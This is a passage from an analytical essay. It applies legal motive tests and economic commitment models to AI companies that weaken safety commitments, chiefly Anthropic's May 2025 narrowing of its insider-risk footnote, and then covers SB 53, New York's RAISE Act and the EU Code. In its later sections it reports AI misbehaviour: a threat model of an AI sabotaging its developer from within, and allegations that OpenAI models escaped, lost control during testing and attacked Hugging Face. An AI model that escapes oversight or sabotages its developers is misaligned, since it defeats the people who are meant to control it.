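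The Court soon retreated, saying in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that *Palmer* had not made the purpose of a law generally irrelevant. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), it explained how to prove a bad purpose. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of about 64,000 residents were black. The village refused to rezone the land, and the developer alleged racial discrimination.

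The Court held that race need not have been the village's only or main motive, as long as it was one motivating factor. It then listed evidence from which a judge may infer motive:

- the effect of the decision, and whether it falls more heavily on one group
- the historical background
- the sequence of events that led up to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure
- departures from the considerations that normally decide such cases
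- minutes, reports and statements by the people who decided

The developer lost on this point because the land had been zoned for single-family homes since 1959 and the village had followed its usual procedure. Most of the list works well for judging an AI company, because outsiders can often check dates, procedures and past practice without seeing private messages.

In a later case the Court limited what a judge may infer from foreseeable effects. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for government jobs, and nearly all its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that legislators' knowledge that the rule would harm women did not prove they had adopted it for that reason. Similarly, an assessor can't conclude that a company made a revision to save money just because the company knew it would.

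### Whether the motive made a difference

Fred Doyle, a public school teacher in Ohio, argued with cafeteria staff, swore about his pupils and made an obscene gesture at two girls. He also told a local radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The school board declined to renew his contract, citing both the gesture and the call to the radio station. The Constitution protected the call, so a lower court gave him his job back.

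In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the lower court's inquiry was incomplete. If the board would have dropped Doyle anyway, the call should not leave him better off than if he had never made it. Doyle had to show that the call was a motivating factor. The board then had to show that it would probably have made the same decision without the call, which it eventually did.

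This arrangement requires the side with the evidence to answer the harder question. Doyle could point to the board's letter, but only the board knew what it would have done otherwise. Later rulings have moved the burden in some fields. Since *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), employees alleging age discrimination have had to prove from the start that age made the difference.

A company can't meet the test with a reason it discovered after it acted. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper sacked an employee, who sued for age discrimination. The newspaper then learned that she had copied confidential documents, and said it would have sacked her for that. The Court wrote that the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have", although the discovery could reduce what it owed her.

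The same rule would count against Tarn's executives, because they did not know about the laboratory's poor security when they dropped the outside test to save a contract. Even if they had known, they would still have to show that the poor security would have led them to drop the test without the contract.

### Whether the stated reason was real

In March 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. Ross said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau expected the question to discourage some households from responding.

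But documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office. His staff had looked for a department that would request it, and two offices had turned them down before Ross approached the attorney general directly.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the law allowed a citizenship question and that Ross could reasonably have chosen to include one. But it also held, by five votes to four, that the voting rights explanation was contrived, and it sent the matter back to the department. The government ran out of time, and the census went ahead without the question.

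The Court never determined why Ross wanted the question. It compared his explanation with the documents and found that they didn't match. An assessor can do the same with a company, which is much easier than identifying the real motive or measuring its strength.

The majority kept its ruling narrow, saying that officials may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one and that judges should not reject an explanation merely because politics also played a part. The ruling also depends on federal agencies' legal duty to explain their decisions, which legislatures don't have. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

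### The but-for test and a divided board

The but-for test gives an awkward result for the board of an engineer, a diplomat and a banker, who each supported a revision for a reason the other two rejected. Without the banker's concern about revenue, the revision would still have passed 2–1. The same is true if only the engineer's reason or only the diplomat's is removed. No single reason is therefore a but-for cause of the decision, although the three together produced it. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* similarly argues that the test is often inadequate in discrimination cases because most of them involve at least two possible factors.

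The decision is also untainted under the sole-motive and primary-motive tests, since each reason moved one director. The banker's reason counts only under the any-motive test, so of the four tests, that one best describes how this board reached its decision. In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright defended a more exact version of the idea, in which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. The banker and the engineer together were enough to pass the revision, and the engineer alone was not, so the banker's reason was a cause.

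Used alone, however, the any-motive test is too strict. It would discredit a revision that a hundred directors supported for good reasons and one director supported for money. The two steps of *Mt. Healthy* avoid this problem. An assessor first asks whether a commercial motive contributed, and then whether the revision would have passed without it.

At the second step, the assessor should remove all the improper motives together. Suppose the diplomat had instead wanted to lift the share price before selling stock. Removing only the diplomat's motive or only the banker's would leave a 2–1 majority, so neither would appear decisive if tested alone. Removing both leaves only the engineer in favour, and the revision fails. On the original board, removing the one commercial motive leaves two of the three votes in favour, so the revision stands. The proper reasons, taken together, were a but-for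 cause, because without them only the banker would have voted yes.

Counting votes this way assumes that the directors did not influence each other. If the banker had persuaded the engineer that nobody could measure the thresholds, removing the banker's motive might have removed two votes. The Supreme Court addressed this kind of influence in an employment case, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). A hospital sacked an army reservist after supervisors who resented his military duties made accusations against him. The manager who made the decision did not share their resentment, but the Court held that the hospital could still be liable if the supervisors had meant to get him sacked and their accusations led to it.

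In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Court refused to extend the rule to legislatures because legislators have a duty to exercise their own judgement and are not agents of a bill's sponsor. A company's directors have a similar duty. But if they approve a technical policy based largely on what the officers who drafted it tell them, they are more like the hospital's manager than like legislators. An assessor should then examine the officers' motives, even though they had no vote.

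### What Anthropic changed in May 2025

A small revision to Anthropic's policy is a better test case than version 3.0 because the revision's timing raised suspicion. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, had an ASL-3 security standard that required the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights, including attempts by employees. In a footnote, the company promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

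On 14 May, Anthropic rewrote the footnote in version 2.2 to promise controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from insiders with no access to systems that process model weights. The standard now excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access.

Eight days later, on 22 May, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). This was the first model Anthropic had released under the standard, which it used because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections.

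Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. For models that could help amateurs make weapons, the company thought the main danger was large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and said the relatively few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could do an entry-level researcher's work, it worried mainly that the AI would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require stealing the model.

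Critics disliked both the timing and the argument. The day after the announcement, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had quietly weakened its own requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because many technical staff might have the relevant access and because a stolen model could spread widely or help a less careful developer speed up its research. He also found it hard to see why Anthropic needed new wording if its security had already met the old wording. He allowed that there could be an innocent explanation, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep.

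The footnote mattered in November 2025, when *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude, could extract its weights if their executives wanted to. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He and Karnofsky then pointed to the May revision, which Karnofsky said put this kind of theft out of scope.

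Habryka had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff with the relevant access, perhaps 50 to 100 people. He thought the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but agreed to push for clearer wording. The broader reading is hard to reconcile with the changelog, which discussed only the small number of *employees* who might steal a model.

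### Applying the tests to the May revision

The list from *Arlington Heights* is a convenient way to organise the evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Effect | Anybody who could request access to the relevant systems fell outside the standard, and Anthropic gave no figure for how many people that was |
| Background | Six weeks earlier, version 2.1 had dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time ASL-3 models were ready |
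| Sequence of events | The change took effect eight days before the first release under the standard |
| Procedure | Anthropic published the new text and logged the change with its reasons, as its rules required |
| Usual considerations | The policy already allowed temporary substitutes for a missing safeguard, so rewriting the standard was not the only way to release the model |
| Statements | The changelog discusses how attacks might happen, and the company's website calls the change "a minor revision" |

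The timing is the strongest evidence of a commercial motive, and version 2.1 strengthens it. Anthropic could have narrowed the footnote when it revised the policy in March, but left it alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) dates the decision to use the standard for its next top model to after the February launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company may therefore have known in March that it would soon have to meet the standard.

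But a release can also be an innocent reason for the timing. A company about to apply a standard for the first time has to work out exactly what it requires, and may find a vague phrase such as "most insider risk" impossible to check. The same report describes controls that go beyond the narrowed footnote. An employee who needed access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expired. When it announced the protections, Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. This evidence does not prove that the company met the old standard, but it makes a large shortfall less likely.

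Under the any-motive test, the revision is probably tainted, since it would be surprising if the wish to avoid delaying the coming release had played no part. Under the sole-motive test, it almost certainly isn't, because the company's argument about how attacks would happen is serious, and even Habryka thought Anthropic's security commitments had been unrealistically aggressive. The primary-motive test is inconclusive, because the documents don't show how much weight anyone gave to either consideration.

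The answer to the but-for test depends on which decision an assessor considers. Without the release, Anthropic probably would not have changed the footnote in mid-May. Whether it would ever have changed the footnote is much less clear. Anthropic's argument for the change does not depend on the date, and its later conduct is consistent with that argument. In version 3.0, Anthropic included strong protection against malicious insiders in its recommendations for the whole industry, and recommended it only for models that could dramatically speed up research. But the same commercial pressure could also explain that choice.

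On this evidence, the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof. If Anthropic had to show that it would have made the change anyway, as the school board had to in *Mt. Healthy*, it would need something like a draft from before the release was expected, or an audit showing that it met the old wording on 13 May. Its changelog and announcement contain neither, so it would probably lose. The critics would probably lose if they had to prove that the change would not have happened without the release, which is the standard an employee must meet in an age discrimination case.

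Under the test from the census case, courts ask whether the stated reason was contrived. The public documents don't show that Anthropic chose a conclusion and then searched for an argument, as Ross's staff did. The mismatch between "employees" in the changelog and the broader reading in November is a reason for suspicion. But Karnofsky may have read the footnote differently from whoever drafted the changelog, and a disagreement six months later is weak evidence of what the company believed in May.

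### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

The judges in the census case had far better evidence than someone judging Anthropic's footnote has. The lawsuit added more than 12,000 pages to the official record, including internal emails. In *Arlington Heights*, the developer's lawyers could question members of the village board about the information they had when they voted. Someone judging the footnote has two versions of a policy, some published explanations and a few exchanges on a forum. They can ask for drafts and audits, but without a subpoena they can't make the company hand anything over.

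A refusal is also harder to interpret outside court. Clinton told Habryka that he could not discuss specific partners. A judge could hear evidence about them in private and find out whether the secrecy was protecting the model weights or saving the company from embarrassment. If an assessor treats every refusal as an admission, that will be unfair to companies with real secrets, but ignoring refusals gives companies a reason to keep quiet.

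Nobody has assigned a burden of proof, either. Courts need one because somebody must lose when the evidence is evenly balanced, and they choose it partly according to which mistake would be worse. A rater who expects companies to prove their innocence will reach different results from the same documents than one who expects critics to prove guilt, so raters should say which rule they are using. Courts also sometimes start with a presumption in the defendant's favour. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to presume that legislators who draw electoral districts act in good faith. That presumption comes partly from respect for elected bodies, and AI companies are not entitled to it.

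Finally, a judge has to decide the case, but an assessor can report a probability. In the earlier calculation, a costly promise had a credibility of 0.25 if the evidence pointed to a commercial motive and 0.58 if it pointed to real learning. An assessor who thinks the two explanations are equally likely can use the average, about 0.41, and change it if a dated draft turns up.

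## Choosing whether to penalise the change, the motive or its concealment

Job applicants, officials and rival companies read assessors' ratings, so publishing a low credibility estimate, such as 0.41, harms the company and affects how it will treat the next commitment it finds awkward. Assessors should therefore consider what companies will do once they know how assessors respond to weakened commitments.

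An assessor could penalise a company whenever it weakens a commitment (the change rule), only when it does so for a bad motive (the motive rule), or only when it hides the change or explains it falsely (the concealment rule). A penalty here means a deliberate response, such as a worse grade, a public rebuke or a cancelled contract. Trusting the company less doesn't count as a penalty, because people can't decide to trust a company they have come to doubt.

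### How two companies would respond to each rule

Suppose a steady company discovers that one of its safety tests keeps flagging harmless models. Dropping the test would spare the company trouble worth 4 points to it. An opportunist has a similar test that works well, but wants to drop it so that it can release a product early, which would be worth 10 points. (The points, like the rates below, are invented.)

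Under the change rule, both companies face the same penalty. If it is 7 points, the steady company keeps its useless test, while the opportunist accepts the penalty and drops its good one. A 12-point penalty would stop the opportunist, but the steady company would still keep its useless test.

The change rule also discourages companies from making commitments at all. A steady company might think a new test has an even chance of proving useless. If it did, the company would keep running it, at 4 points of trouble, to avoid the 12-point penalty for dropping it, so the expected trouble is 2 points. If announcing the test would earn only 1.5 points of goodwill, the company would do better to promise nothing. An opportunist could promise "appropriate safeguards", which is so vague that nobody could show the company had weakened it.

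Penalising every revision would also strengthen a company's incentive not to find danger. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under Anthropic's old policy, although he did not think the pressure had led to unreasonable decisions. Outsiders find a lenient test result much harder to spot than a new version of a policy.

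The motive rule looks fairer because it spares companies that change for good reasons. In the earlier calculation, evidence of a commercial motive turned up for 50% of opportunists and 10% of steady companies. At those rates, the opportunist would lose 15 points on average from a 30-point penalty, which is enough to deter it. The steady company would lose 3 points on average and would still gain by dropping its useless test.

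But an opportunist can learn to hide its motive. Its executives can stop discussing contracts in writing and commission a report on the test's faults. Suppose this cuts its risk of exposure from 50% to 15%. The penalty would then have to be about 67 points to deter it. Assessors wrongly accuse the steady company 10% of the time, so that company would lose nearly 7 points on average by correcting its mistake, which is more than the correction is worth. Any penalty large enough to deter the opportunist would therefore also deter the steady company from making the correction.

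In general, a penalty can stop the opportunist and spare the steady company only if:

opportunist's chance of a penalty / steady company's chance of a penalty > opportunist's gain / steady company's gain

Here the right side is 10/4, or 2.5. Under the change rule the left side is 1, because both companies are certain to be penalised. Under the motive rule it starts at 5 but falls to 1.5 as the opportunist gets better at making excuses.

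Under the concealment rule, the steady company can protect itself by publishing the change along with its test results. To catch an opportunist that gives a false reason, assessors only need to show that the reason doesn't fit the evidence, as in the census case. Suppose they catch 30% of these opportunists and wrongly accuse only 2% of steady companies that publish. The left side is then 15. On average, a 50-point penalty would take 15 points from a lying opportunist, more than it hoped to gain, and only 1 from the steady company.

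The opportunist could instead admit that it is dropping a good test to make money, and the concealment rule would not stop it. Whether it benefits from admitting this depends on how customers, staff and governments react. In the experiments on admitted motives, a company lost little by admitting an interest that was already obvious. If nobody acts on the admission, the public knows the truth but still loses a useful test.

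| Rule | Steady company with a mistaken commitment | Opportunist with a sound commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Keeps the mistake, or avoids making commitments | Drops the commitment if the gain exceeds the penalty, or promises only vague things |
| Motive | Corrects the mistake, at some risk of a false accusation | Drops the commitment and prepares a good excuse |
| Concealment | Corrects the mistake and publishes the evidence | Admits its motive, or keeps the commitment if people would react badly enough |

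### Why an honest company may still have to pay

Sometimes a company with a good reason to weaken a commitment can't publish its evidence. If Tarn had dropped the outside test because the laboratory's computers were badly protected, saying so would have helped thieves. Economists have studied how to enforce promises when outsiders can't check whether someone had a good reason to depart from them.

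In "Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information" (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter asked how a cartel could hold together if its members couldn't see how much the others were selling. The members have agreed to limit their output in order to keep the price high. A low price may mean that one of them secretly sold more than agreed, or only that demand was weak. They can deter cheating as follows:

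1. The members choose a trigger price in advance.
2. While the market price stays above the trigger, they all keep their output low.
3. When it falls below the trigger, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, whatever caused the fall.
4. When the period ends, they go back to the agreement.

A cartel member who cheats earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If price wars last long enough, cheating is unprofitable and nobody does it. Every price war in the model therefore results from weak demand, and the members know this. They still have to carry out the price war, because if they forgave low prices whenever everyone was probably innocent, members could cheat safely.

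Matthew Canzoneri applied this idea to central banks in "Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information" (1985). In simplified form, the problem arises like this:

1. A central bank promises low inflation, and workers and employers rely on the promise when they agree wages.
2. Unexpected inflation would then make labour cheaper and raise employment for a while, which tempts the bank to break its promise.
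3. The bank also has a private forecast of how much money people will want to hold. If they will want more, the bank can create more without causing inflation.
4. If inflation turns out to be high, the bank can blame its forecast, and nobody outside can tell an honest error from an invented forecast.

A law that fixed the growth of the money supply would remove the temptation, but it would also prevent the bank from using its forecast. Canzoneri's alternative works like the cartel's price war. If inflation passes a certain level, workers and employers stop believing the bank's promise for a time and set wages in expectation of higher inflation. This gives the bank a reason to be honest, but it sometimes punishes the bank for an honest error.

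How large the penalty must be depends on how well outsiders can distinguish honesty from cheating. It deters cheating if:

penalty × (chance of a penalty after cheating − chance after honest conduct) > gain from cheating

Suppose a company gains 2 points by cheating and is penalised half the time when it cheats, but 10% of the time when it is honest. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed 5 points, so an honest company loses about 0.5 points on average. If an independent reviewer cuts the honest company's risk to 2% and raises the cheat's to 90%, a penalty of about 2.3 points is enough, and the honest company's average loss falls to about 0.05 points.

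This supports a modest penalty for any AI company that weakens a commitment for reasons it won't let anybody check, even if the company is probably honest. A rater could lower the company's grade for a year and say that the lower grade is not an accusation. The company could avoid the penalty by showing its evidence to a trusted reviewer in private, as Tarn could have done with the laboratory's security problems.

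The cartel's members fix the trigger in advance and end each price war on schedule, but critics of AI companies often do neither. A penalty that critics invent afterwards can't deter a company, and once a company has permanently lost standing, it has little left to gain from behaving well. The penalty is also harder for a rater to carry out. Cartel members join a price war because it would be foolish to hold back output while the others compete, but a rater has to keep marking down a company it believes is innocent, which few people would find easy to defend.

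### Setting the cost of breaking a promise

In "Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy" (1992), Susanne Lohmann worked out how costly it should be to set a commitment aside. She began with an idea of the economist Kenneth Rogoff's, that a government tempted by inflation should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Such a banker keeps inflation low but does too little for employment in a severe slump. Lohmann therefore let the government overrule the banker at a cost:

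1. The government fixes the cost of overruling the banker in advance.
2. After a small shock to the economy, overruling isn't worth the cost, so the banker's policy stands.
3. After a severe shock, the government would be willing to pay. The banker foresees this and changes policy just enough to avoid being overruled.
4. The government therefore gets a flexible response in an emergency without actually having to overrule anyone.

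In Lohmann's model, the best penalty for overruling the central banker is above zero but limited. With no penalty, the banker's independence would have no effect, and if overruling were impossible, the country would be stuck with the wrong policy in a disaster.

Suppose dropping a safety rule is usually worth 3 points to an AI company, but 20 in an emergency. A penalty of 5 points would protect the rule from everyday temptations and still let the company act in an emergency. But this works only if changes made for good reasons are worth more to the company than changes made for bad ones. For the two companies described earlier, the honest correction was worth 4 points and the selfish change 10. An early lead with a new model could be worth far more to an AI company than correcting a bad test, so a fixed penalty would often stop the wrong change.

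A burden that falls more heavily on opportunists would work better. If a company had to give three months' notice before weakening a commitment, the steady company would have to keep running its useless test a little longer and might lose 1 point. The opportunist wants to release its product early, so it could lose most of its 10 points by waiting. An exception could cover real emergencies. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its footnote on insider risk eight days before it first released a model under that standard. It would have had to meet the old wording, use a temporary substitute or delay the release.

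Public anger is another consequence of weakening a commitment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's commitments were very good for safety, and for getting policies adopted, as long as the company acted as though breaking them would harm it. He says Karnofsky takes the angry reaction to version 3.0 as one more reason to avoid hard commitments, and replies that this anger was what enforced the company's commitments.

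### Do critics punish companies for having made promises?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post no longer took anything Anthropic said at face value, but was distressed that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". This is a common complaint. If critics behave this way, a sensible company will conclude that it should never have promised anything.

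One reply is that Anthropic received something in exchange for its promise. Habryka says the scaling policy gave employees social licence to work at the company and got critics to leave them alone. If a company gains 10 points of goodwill by making a promise and loses 10 by breaking it, it ends up level with one that never promised, and it has had the benefit of the goodwill in the meantime. The loss takes back what the company gained more than it punishes the company.

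The complaint is also about a fairly small group of people who follow AI safety closely and had expected more of Anthropic. Outside that group, OpenAI has been in much more trouble, as the lawsuits against it show. Disappointment may explain why people criticise Anthropic more loudly without thinking it is worse. McInnis, one of the harshest critics of version 3.0, still called Anthropic's open retreat far more virtuous than lying, and accused every other company of lying more.

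Even so, the complaint is a good objection to using the change rule alone. Suppose Anthropic's old policy merits 80 out of 100 and its new one 60, while a rival's policy has always merited 30. A rater who records only changes will penalise Anthropic but not the rival. It would be better to grade what each company currently promises and report the change separately. A company that openly retreats to 60 should still rank above one that stayed at 30, unless people relied on the old promise and the company misled them. In that case it may have done a wrong that its rival did not.

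### What the law requires a company to explain

California law comes closest to the concealment rule. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer may change its safety framework however it likes, as long as the framework still covers the required subjects. The developer must publish a justification for a material change, but nobody has to approve that justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act doesn't define "material modification".

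The act also bans materially false or misleading statements by a developer about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its own framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption therefore doesn't protect a sincere but careless statement, or a plausible one that the company knew was false. Tarn's claim that outside laboratories were too slow would probably break this rule, because it was about how the company managed risk and the executives knew it was false. A harder case would be a company that gave a true and sensible reason that had played no part in its decision. A court would have to decide whether the statement, though accurate, had misled readers about why the company acted.

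The dispute over the safeguards for OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, shows how the exception could matter. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project said the release had broken the law. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. That acknowledgement is some evidence of good faith. But OpenAI would also have to show that its reading was reasonable, and two outside commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the framework's language was clear.

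California's act requires an inquiry into motive only when a developer is accused of retaliating against a whistleblower. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a violation of the act or a substantial danger to the public. The employee must first show that the report contributed to the developer's decision to punish them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This is the two-step test from *Mt. Healthy* with a heavier burden on the employer. Protecting these employees also helps expose concealment, because employees are often the only people who know that a published reason is false.

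New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 banned only *knowingly* false or materially misleading statements, so the state would have had to prove what a company knew. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature to amend it to follow California's law much more closely.

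The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Besides logging changes to their frameworks, signatories must review at least once a year whether they followed them, and list any failures and the reasons for them. This goes further than California's requirement because it covers a company that quietly stops following its framework without changing the text. However, the explanations go mainly to the EU's AI Office. Signatories only have to publish a summary of the framework, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

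| Law | What a company must say about a material change | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The new text and a justification, within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice | How and why it made the change, with access for the AI Office within five business days | None under the Code; under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

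Only California's attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was. Gallagher thinks a maximum of $1 million will deter very little when OpenAI is valued at $730 billion. By the earlier calculation, a small fine deters lying only if detection is very likely, and a $1 million fine wouldn't deter a lie worth more than that even if detection were certain.

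The ban on misleading statements could also discourage disclosure, because a company can reduce its legal risk by saying as little as possible about catastrophic risk, particularly when its staff are unsure how large that risk is. The good-faith exception should reduce this problem, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer silence. Assessors who want candour should therefore treat a missing explanation as at least as bad as an honest one that turns out to be wrong.

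### Deception without bad intent

American consumer-protection law is usually stricter about misleading statements. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company did not mean to mislead anyone.

Several states have used their own versions of this law against OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits on 14 October 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). At least eight states in all were suing. Most of the allegations concern harm to children and vulnerable adults, but the states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing while the company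 undermined safety for profit. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

The states describe OpenAI's motive in strong terms, but they may not need to prove it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "lying to Iowans". Under Iowa's consumer fraud law, the state generally doesn't have to show that a company intended to deceive anyone or knew its claim was false to get an injunction or refunds. If the state alleges concealment, however, it must show that the company intended people to rely on the omission. Idaho's law covers a business that knew, or with due care should have known, that it was misleading people. Florida had already sued in June. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*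 that the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Such suppression would be evidence of both knowledge and deception.

California followed in November, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relates more closely to safety frameworks. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its models had escaped. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, although OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can contest these claims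 in court.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That may be partly because SB 53's incident rules are narrow. The act covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports, citing Politico, that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI itself revealed the attack. An assessor using the concealment rule should give OpenAI credit for that first disclosure, but still judge the company more harshly if the state proves that it later withheld information.

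Under California's unfair competition law, the state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. If it wins, the judge must consider how wilful the misconduct was when setting the penalty. Assessors could similarly penalise any misleading account of a revision, even if they can't establish the motive, because readers rely on the account whatever the company believed. They could increase the penalty if the company knew the account was false.

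This approach applies only to what companies tell people. Consumer-protection law offers little help when a company openly weakens a sound commitment, because the company hasn't deceived anyone. It is more useful when a company no longer intends to keep a promise but hasn't withdrawn it.

### Anthropic's thinner compliance document

SB 53 also shows how a penalty can discourage strong commitments. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the more it promises there, the greater its legal risk. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act just before it took effect in January 2026. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The state could therefore enforce only the vaguer of the two documents. Gallagher argues that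 an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it explained why it would have two documents. It said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Gallagher's main point that Anthropic could have put more of its existing safeguards into the enforceable document.

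OpenAI has made a similar choice. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California's law, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce them sufficiently. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it describes most of its risk levels for losing control of a model as exploratory. In the same document, it promises to publish its reasons for any material update to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, but makes no such promise about the Preparedness Framework.

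Because Anthropic has both a compliance framework and a scaling policy, its most important revisions may fall outside California's rule on justifications. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the act didn't require the company to justify dropping its pause commitment, which was in the scaling policy. A regulator could argue that the scaling policy counts too, since the act defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a false explanation for version 3.0 could have broken the law in either case.

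A company can want to limit its legal risk without acting in bad faith. If every ambition became legally enforceable, companies would probably publish fewer of them, and the public would learn less about their aims. Keeping two documents, one more ambitious than the other, becomes deceptive if the company lets people think the ambitious one is legally binding. An assessor should check what the company tells customers, recruits and legislators about each document, and should base any estimate of legal enforcement on the less ambitious one.

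Gallagher would prefer companies not to write the standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors hold American companies to. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of meeting them. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to settle on the best standards now, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but doesn't think the job should therefore fall to the companies. Under an arrangement like the one in accounting, a company that wanted a weaker rule would have to show its evidence to a separate body and persuade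 that body to change the rule.
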